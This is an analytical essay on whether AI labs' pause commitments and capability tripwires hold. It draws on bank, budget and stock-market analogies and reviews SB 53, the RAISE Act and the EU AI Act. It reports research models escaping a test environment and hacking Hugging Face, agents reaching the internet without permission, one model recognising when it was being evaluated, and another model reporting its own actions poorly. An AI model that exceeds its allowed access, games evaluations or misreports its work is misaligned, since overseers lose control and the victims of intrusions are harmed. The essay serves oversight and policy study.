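OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had set standards for the safeguards and security that a Critical model needs (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standards, although it must then apply them during development as well as before release. The rule sets no minimum length for the halt, and OpenAI decides when it begins and ends.

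### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started training several research models in May and June that it did not intend to release. In July, to find out what one of them could do, it gave the model a very hard set of cybersecurity tasks with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Copies of the model that were stuck on those 198 looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped the test environment, shared what they found with one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

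OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It called the incident a "warning shot".

Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore be dangerous itself. OpenAI ran these tests partly to decide which safeguards its models would need on release, but the model needed strong containment during the test.

Agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff considered one early signal and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A simple tripwire requiring staff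 to stop any test in which a model reached the internet without permission might have prevented the breach.

Several experts told Nolan that the research model appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought it had on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. In September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did quarantine that model's weights, which made the rating less urgent, but the model had still broken into a real company's systems without instructions to do so.

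### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that the model was Critical, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

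On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of its other work with Astra. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

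OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, apparently the same run, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which the framework required a halt. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days before confirming this.

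OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the confirmation. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Other users would get a version with filters that OpenAI warned might sometimes block legitimate work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

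Some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra was safe enough to release was about misuse. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other evidence was about whether the model would misbehave on its own. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

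The zero is less reassuring because Astra often recognised when it was in a test, according to Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's aims either way. OpenAI therefore had to rely more on monitoring to catch and stop bad behaviour after release.

### What did the rule do, and what did the incident do?

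The breach at Hugging Face probably led to the two-week pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July, after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach. If that is right, the pause began at least six days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In its September statement, OpenAI also placed the pause after the incident and said it used the time to secure its training systems.

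OpenAI's account in August was less clear. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started. OpenAI had some reason to present the slowdown as the result of its own policy, since following a policy looks better than being forced to act by an accident.

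Crossing the threshold had effects separate from those of the breach. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the breach, so the breach alone gave the company no particular reason to single out that model. After 7 August, Astra was subject to the strictest security requirements and to monitoring whenever it used tools, even outside training and tests. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and outside organisations test it. The rule probably explains why the public heard about the danger within a day, and why OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

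The breach and the threshold both helped delay the largest run, and OpenAI's statements do not separate their effects. By 6 August, the company had spent more than two weeks securing its systems because of the breach. Without that head start, it might have needed a longer pause to write and meet a standard for Critical models, or settled for a weaker one.

### The halt OpenAI promised and the slowdown it carried out

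| | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches Critical | Acted once it could not rule this out, 25 days before confirming it |
| Action | Halt further development | Paused work that did not meet new security requirements and continued the rest |
| End | OpenAI has specified standards for Critical safeguards | Restarted the largest run once new requirements were in place |
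| Length | Not stated | Two weeks for reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and longer for the largest run |
| Cost | Not stated | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |

If the hold on the largest run also began after the disclosure of 21 July, it lasted at most 38 days. The effect on OpenAI's work is harder to estimate, because OpenAI disclosed how much computing power its new monitoring used but not how much work it had lost. Outsiders also cannot tell how late Astra was without knowing when OpenAI first planned to release it.

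Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. On a strict reading, it began only when OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. By then the company had written its new requirements, so it may not have had to halt at all. On a more cautious reading, the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI broke it by continuing some of Astra's training. But OpenAI could reply that it set stricter requirements that day and paused whatever did not meet them.

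OpenAI acted earlier than its rule required, but it stopped less work than the word "halt" suggests. A clearer rule would have named the work that had to stop and required OpenAI to have the safeguards working, not just specified, before that work resumed.

The response was fast compared with lawmaking. OpenAI took a few days to test Astra, announced its conclusion the next day, and restarted its largest run three weeks later. The quickest route in the earlier comparison of response times, a rule made in advance with inspectors already in place, took three months. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI because the company had a head start on security and was applying its own rule to itself. OpenAI also missed the research models' unauthorised activity for weeks.

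OpenAI was also willing to slow down before its main rival did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic maintained it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. By 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, although its written assessment had not called for a pause. The company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

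### Earlier crossings

Claude Opus 4 triggered a written rule before Astra did. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon. This was a precaution, but the policy then in force required it. Anthropic released the model with the safeguards on.

OpenAI's first High ratings for biology, like Anthropic's activation, led to stronger safeguards on released products. In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was preparing for models that would reach its High threshold. In July, it applied the safeguards set for that threshold to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites and carry out tasks. OpenAI said it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

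OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Safety experts then accused the company of omitting safeguards that the framework required in case the model acted on bad aims of its own. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Both sides agreed that the model had met the threshold but disagreed about which safeguards the framework then required. The models that attacked Hugging Face five months later worked independently for days, so OpenAI could not have made the same defence for them.

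Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without any comparable rule. AFP (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of security flaws and that Anthropic offered it to only 40 major technology companies. Anthropic's policy at the time set out safeguards for four dangers, but cyberattacks were not among them, so the restriction appears to have been voluntary. A week later, OpenAI also limited access to its latest cybersecurity model.

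Anthropic's voluntary decision was stricter than the one OpenAI made under a written threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI sold Astra to the public and restricted only its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Astra's safeguards may have justified the wider release, but the comparison shows that a written threshold does not always produce more restraint than a company's own judgement. However, because Anthropic's decision was voluntary, the company could reverse it at any time without breaking a promise.

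### The halts of late September

OpenAI stopped twice more within a few days in September, for different reasons. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching American government websites. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

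Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives another cause for the pause, which is that one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error that month to gain limited internet access. Condon's report links the pause to the government websites mainly by its timing, so the configuration error was probably the more direct cause. OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, so the pause lasted at most about four weeks, possibly twice as long as the one in the summer.

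On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) states that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its task and at reporting what it had done.

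Test results therefore stopped this release before the model could cause a public incident. That is close to what a tripwire should do, but the tests measured the model's behavior, whereas High and Critical describe what a model can do. The bar Jain mentioned appears to have been an internal release standard, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework's thresholds. The delay was also relatively cheap, since OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of caution was especially useful.

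### Do tripwires fire?

| Case | What prompted it | What the company did | What was at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out help with weapons | Released it with level 3 safeguards | Written threshold that required precaution |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Released it with High safeguards | Written threshold, applied as a precaution |
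| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High rating for cybersecurity | Released it without some safeguards that critics thought it needed | Written threshold with a disputed response |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding security flaws | Limited it to about 40 companies | Free decision |
| OpenAI, two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Breach at Hugging Face | Paused some reinforcement learning | Incident |
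| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical | Paused some work, then limited access to cybersecurity abilities | Written threshold, applied as a precaution |
| Anthropic, training pauses, disclosed in September 2026 | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Paused some training | Incident |
| OpenAI, second training pause, September 2026 | Internet access through a configuration error, and possibly the government websites | Paused training of its latest models | Incident |
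| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in behaviour tests | Called off the October release | Internal release standard |

Written thresholds have led companies to act before they had proof of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards while they were still unsure what their models could do. This is encouraging for people who worry that companies will use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

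The thresholds mostly led companies to add safeguards or limit access. The broad pauses in training followed incidents. Of the thresholds covered here, only Astra's called for a halt, and it led to a partial halt that overlapped with a pause already under way. Incidents are a poor trigger for pauses in a fast takeoff, because the first serious one might be too large to recover from.

The cases also concern weapons, hacking or unauthorised behaviour, but AI that improves AI could be harder to stop. Limiting customers' access is useful when a model could help criminals, but it doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research. A working attack on a well-defended browser is much clearer evidence than an estimate of how far AI has sped up research.

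Hacking also has victims, who may raise the alarm themselves. Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside a company would notice in the same way if its research suddenly doubled in speed. Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, but this did not immediately stop any work.

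## Why do commitments made in advance give way, and what makes them hold?

A company that promises to pause in future gets most of the benefit immediately. The promise reassures staff and lawmakers, and the company gives up very little while the pause is still years away. When the pause falls due, the company has already had the benefit and faces only the losses from pausing. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping later.

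### Good intentions are not enough

The standard account comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to pay for dams and levees. Builders foresee this, so they build. If the government announced that it would never protect the houses, builders would not believe it. A law against building there works better, because it leaves no houses to protect.

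The government in this example means well and makes the best available choice at every step. It still ends up worse off than if it had no choice, because other people act on what they expect it to do. Kydland and Prescott show the same for inflation, using a simple model:

unemployment = natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the level of unemployment when inflation matches what people expected, and k is a positive constant. Unexpected inflation would lower unemployment, so a government free to choose its policy is tempted to cause some. Workers and firms learn to expect it, so unemployment returns to its natural rate and the country has higher inflation with no benefit.

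A pledge to pause can fail in the same way. If rivals expect a careful company to resume work as soon as they pull ahead, the pledge gives them no reason to slow down.

Patents are a closer analogy when people believed the pledge, as with someone who joined Anthropic partly because it had promised to pause. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected copying would have had less reason to invent. A company can likewise gain by dropping a promise after people have acted on it, but fewer people will then act on its next promise.

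### How to tie one's own hands

Two decades earlier, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had described how people make such promises believable by visibly giving up some of their freedom to choose. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth, so the seller can believe that $16,000 is the final offer.

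An AI company that wants others to believe it will pause must face a similar loss if it breaks that commitment, and it must be unable to escape the loss. Anthropic's staff had compared the company's policy to the mast that held Ulysses, but the company could change the policy.

Schelling also warns against leaving room for judgement. If a limit is vague, both sides will find it convenient to agree that nobody has crossed it, even when someone has. A precise rule often has to target something visible instead of the real concern, for example by punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. This is another reason for AI tripwires to use easily observed triggers, such as the end of a training run.

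Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right to be sued", because without it nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. Nobody had an obvious right to sue OpenAI over its promise to assist a rival, so the promise was easier to make but less valuable to its recipients.

### Two companies and a penalty

A small example shows how large the loss has to be. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two companies each decide whether to pause or race, and their gains are:

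| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −9, B gets 8 |
| Company A races | A gets 8, B gets −9 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Without penalties, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, racing yields 8 instead of 5, and if the other races, racing yields 0 instead of −9. Both therefore race and get 0, although both would prefer to pause together and get 5.

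Now suppose that both have promised to pause, and that breaking the promise carries a penalty. The penalty needed to keep a company to its promise depends on what its rival does:

if the rival pauses: 8 − penalty < 5, so the penalty must be above 3

if the rival races: 0 − penalty < −9, so the penalty must be above 9

A penalty of 4 on each company for racing can sustain a joint pause, but only while each trusts the other to pause. If each expects the other to race, both will race despite the penalty.

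Trust can also be partial. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 5*q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 8*q* minus the penalty. Pausing is better if:

penalty > 9 − 6*q*

The penalty must be above 6 when companies are 50% confident in each other, but only above 3.6 when they are 90% confident. Inspections that raise this confidence can therefore partly replace penalties.

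A unilateral promise to pause, regardless of what the rival does, needs the larger penalty. It also gives a rival that has made no promise a reason to race, because the rival gets 8 by racing and 5 by pausing.

A conditional promise, to pause for as long as the rival does, makes pausing the rival's better choice, because if the rival races, the company resumes work and the rival gets 0. The company will keep the promise only if breaking it carries a penalty of just over 3. This is a better argument for conditional promises than the usual complaint that pausing alone is unfair.

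However, the company has to find out in time that its rival has resumed. If it catches cheating with probability *d*, and the rival gets 8 when undetected and 0 when caught, cheating is worth 8(1 − *d*) to the rival. This is less than 5 if *d* is above 37.5%, so even mediocre inspection would be enough. If racing alone brought 50 instead of 8, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of cheating.

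Schelling notes that if one side moves first and the other can see the move, only the second side has to be able to bind itself, but if they move at the same time, both must. AI companies are closer to moving at the same time, because any of them could resume research in secret.

### What could raise the cost of breaking a promise?

A law can impose the same penalty on every company it covers, so the smaller penalty may be enough. But lawmakers can loosen a law when it begins to hurt, and it may not apply to foreign rivals.

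A contract lets someone outside the company claim the penalty, but the parties can agree to cancel it. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An AI company's investors would be especially poor partners for such a contract, since they would often profit from releasing the company. Contracts with many unconnected people would be harder to cancel, but a contract between rivals could break competition law.

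Outside control of amendments means the company needs someone else's consent to change its rule. Schelling gives the example of a buyer's agent whose board has set a maximum price and cannot meet again for months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a right to be consulted but no veto. Even a veto would do little if the company could replace or persuade the people who held it.

Published verification puts the company's reputation at stake. This works only if outsiders can see the promise, can tell whether the company kept it, and care whether it did. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure other countries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Customers might also forgive a company that broke its promise and gave them a better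 model.

A delay before changes take effect gives people time to object. Kydland and Prescott suggested that economic rules set by Congress should take effect only after two years, and that changing them should be slow except in emergencies. In an eighteen-month AI takeoff, a two-year delay would prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the rules until the takeoff was over. A delay of a month or two would be more practical and still give more notice than Anthropic is required to give. It would also need an exception for emergencies, and a company losing a race would be quick to declare an emergency.

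Making a company's commitment conditional on what its rivals do reduces the penalty needed to make it hold, as in the two-company example. But if the company can decide for itself that a rival is careless, as OpenAI's clause allows, the condition gives it an excuse to drop the commitment.

Promises can also be split into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to give first, but they can take turns giving small amounts, each stopping if the other does. AI companies could similarly start with short pauses and lengthen them as each one keeps its word. A fast takeoff might leave too little time for this, and a rival can cheat in steps too small to provoke a response.

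All these devices can bind a company to the wrong action, so the harder a rule is to change, the more important it is to get the trigger and the response right. Anthropic once planned for security standards that it later thought no company could meet alone. If a rule that nobody could amend had required the company to meet those standards before any further training, it might have stopped the company indefinitely, even if other safeguards would have worked.

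### American banks after 1991

*Time Consistency*, a primer from Money and Banking, counts bank regulation among the fields where the idea is especially important. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused regulators of acting too late against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with tripwires based on capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

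GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the tripwires worked. If a bank's total capital fell below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, the bank had to produce a plan to rebuild its capital. Stricter measures followed below 6%. Other ratios could also trigger these two levels. If the bank's tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, fell to 2% of total assets, regulators generally had to close the bank within 90 days.

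The economy was strong for most of the next fifteen years, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of the tripwires. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks tripped the wires and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the government's deposit insurance fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without tripping a wire. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the tripwires might have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance.

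A review by inspectors general found that regulators had mostly applied the rule appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). It attributed the problems to the rule's reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

Capital falls only after a bank has recognised its losses, so it gives a late warning. By early 2007, bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at banks that would later fail and 0.64% at comparable healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that tripped a wire and then failed had been below the capital standard for two quarters or less.

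The trigger came late, and regulators' discretion to act earlier did not make up for it. They had often seen the trouble coming. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. Regulators acted sooner in later cases.

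The loss figures probably understate what the tripwires achieved, because they leave out banks that stayed healthy to avoid them. Officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital for this reason, and that the law helped state regulators close banks when others pressed them to wait. But some officials and an industry group thought large banks were more likely to get help or extra time.

GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. These would catch more failing banks but also restrict some healthy ones. AI companies face the same choice, because a threshold that depends on several months of faster research lags as bank capital does.

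### Congress and its deficit targets

In 1985 Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum federal deficit for each year and required a balanced budget by 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the president had to order automatic spending cuts, divided equally between defence and other programmes. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) gives the original and revised targets, and *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) records what happened to the cuts.

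| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target after 1987 ($ billion) | Automatic cuts ($ billion) | What became of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | Not revised | 11.7 | They took full effect |
| 1987 | 144 | Not revised | None | None needed |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 20.0 | A budget agreement replaced them after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | None | None needed |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 16.1 | A later law reduced them to 4.55 |
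| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 83.4 projected | Congress replaced the system first |

In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it let an official of Congress compel the president to act. The following year Congress gave control of the trigger to the president's budget director, but also loosened the targets and postponed the balanced budget to 1993.

Measurement was another weak point. The law judged each year's deficit by a single projection made in August, so officials could delay spending until after the measurement or sell assets to improve one year's figure. The law required no automatic cuts for 1989, but the deficit came to $152 billion, $16 billion above even the revised target, according to figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Economic and Budget Outlook*. The 1990 projection effectively left out $20 billion spent on rescuing savings and loan institutions, because a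 separate body outside the budget had borrowed the money. In the three years when cuts were triggered, Keith reports, the actual deficit exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average.

By October 1990, the law required cuts of 34.7% to defence programmes and 31.6% to the others it covered. Congress and the president instead agreed to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and replaced the targets with different rules.

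This was a partial success. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the act, later said that its purpose had always been to force a compromise, never to carry out the cuts. The threat of huge cuts probably helped to produce the 1990 agreement, but the targets did not hold because the people they constrained could rewrite them. The threat of a pause that would cost an AI company a third of its business might similarly lead the company to negotiate, without the pause ever taking effect.

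The 1990 rules covered new spending and tax decisions, which Congress controlled more directly than the deficit. They lasted more than a decade, with only two small rounds of automatic cuts, both for 1991. Congress later passed special laws to avoid cuts, and in 2002 it set the remaining balances to zero.

### Four days of a Chinese circuit breaker

China's stock-market circuit breaker was a fully automatic tripwire. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes to let investors calm down. At 7%, it would stop for the rest of the day. Regulators published a draft in September 2015, announced the final rule in December and applied it from the first trading day of 2016 (CFA Institute, *China's Circuit Breaker*, 2016).

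The index fell 5% on 4 January, the rule's first day. After the 15-minute halt, investors rushed to sell before the market could close for the day, and the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January the trading day lasted 29 minutes, and the market was open for 14 of them, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

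The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* (2016) explains that the circuit breaker gave shareholders a reason to sell sooner than they otherwise would have. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought its two triggers were too low and too close together. The regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, but accepted that it had done more harm than good. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports its view that the rule had amplified the market's swings.

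The rule worked as written, so the problem was its design. An AI company that expects a pause at a known threshold could similarly rush to finish training runs or generate data before reaching it. The company would gain less by rushing if the rules began to slow its work well before the final threshold, in steps that were far enough apart. The Chinese regulators were also right to keep the ability to drop a bad rule quickly, but that is hard to combine with making good rules difficult to change.

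### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all three cases, a government set the rule, and mistakes were damaging but survivable. The bank insurance fund went into deficit but kept operating, and the Chinese market reopened the next day under different rules. If a tripwire failed during an AI takeoff, people might not get the chance to design a better one.

The gains from breaking a promise could also grow much faster in AI than in banking. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that has gained enormous power from AI. They write about governments, but the reasoning also applies to companies. In the two-company example, if the gain from racing alone rose from 8 to 100, the penalty needed to sustain a joint pause would rise from 3 to 95. A fine that a legislature set years earlier could become a minor expense.

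Patell and Guest add that the people in charge can change, and so can their aims, especially as great power comes within reach. One chief executive's sincere promise may not bind the next. Reputation could also matter less near the end of a race, because a company that expects to win decisively may not need anyone's trust afterwards.

They are more hopeful if the other side is uncertain about how much power AI will bring and what its rival wants. A modest increase in trust could then be enough, and the promise might have to hold only until the situation changed.

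AI thresholds are also harder to measure than bank capital. Accountants had defined capital long before the crisis, and hundreds of bank failures gave GAO enough data to test which warning signs worked. AI companies have crossed only a few thresholds, and in most of those cases the company both wrote the threshold and judged whether it had been crossed.

AI should be easier to supervise than banking in one respect. American regulators had more than 8,000 banks to watch in 2006, but only a handful of companies are close to the frontier of AI. A government could afford to keep inspectors at all of them.

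## Can law and outside inspectors bind companies to their tripwires?

A law can penalize a company for breaking a promise, and an inspector can find out that the company has broken it. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force on the risks of the most powerful AI models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to write rules and follow them. None of them sets a level of ability at which a company has to stop.

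### California's law

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the company must explain how it sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

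The duty to comply is still stronger than a voluntary promise, because the state can now seek a penalty from a company that ignores its own framework. But the company can change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

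A company can also put its strongest promise in a document other than the one it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the new laws, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, so the state could argue that both documents are binding, and OpenAI could reply that only the Frontier Governance Framework is.

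SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The company's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also summarize its assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries. The company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so it would not have to publish one for a model it kept for internal research, even if that model was its best.

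The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out automated AI research, the danger most relevant to a fast takeoff. To count, a risk must be one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company whose research doubled in speed would have to consider the speedup only if it could lead to one of these harms.

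### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's wording on thresholds, changes and internal use. However, it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The state must also agree to the schedule for summaries of internal risks.

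Who enforces it may be the more important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks, so it has experience with inspection. No one has yet tested whether its powers are broad enough to set a capability threshold.

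The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but crossing that threshold does not require a developer to stop. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which each company defines its own risk tiers and proceeds with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is closer to a tripwire than anything in the two American laws, but the company still sets the limits itself. It may also revise its framework, as long as it records the changes and gives the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

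| Rule | Who sets the capability threshold? | Can the company change it? | Does it reach models used only internally? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days | Yes, through the framework and confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days | Yes, on a schedule the state accepts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
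| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | The company | Yes, with a record of changes for the AI Office | Disputed, because the Act exempts research | 3% of yearly sales |

New York's fines are a tenth of what the original act allowed, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California, or about 26 minutes of sales, and $600 million in the EU. California's fine would rarely outweigh what a company gains by racing ahead.

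### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public complaint under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra without assigning any tiers.

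OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and it had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The complaint shows how the law can help by letting outsiders compare a published rule with what the company did and name a specific gap. However, the gap was a missing assessment, and three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

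When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer can count in some circumstances. The law therefore missed the kind of warning that might prompt people to act before anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

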